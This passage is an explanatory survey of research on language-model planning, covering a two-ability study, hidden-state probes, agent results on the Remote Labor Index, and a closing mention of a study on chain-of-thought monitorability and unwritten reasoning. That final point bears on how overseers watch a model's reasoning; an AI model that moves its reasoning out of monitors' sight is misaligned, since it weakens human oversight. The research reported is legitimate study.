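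*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of planning improve. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the results better than a model with one. Larger size and written reasoning made the models better at checking single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it would change. Both helped little with working out whether a goal can be reached at all, or what every route to it must pass through. The models couldn't make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other.

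Giving the models files for recording dead ends and unexplored options rarely helped. For seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning. The researchers also trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. The models may therefore struggle partly because they fail to use information already in their hidden states, although the probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers.

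These results don't describe the strongest current models, which have improved quickly on long tasks. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That score is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan in any useful sense. But an agent on a long project can write down plans, run tools and correct mistakes, so its success reveals little about what the model prepares in its hidden states.

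Planning that a model doesn't write down may depend more on pretraining. In *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Across the Model Lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.
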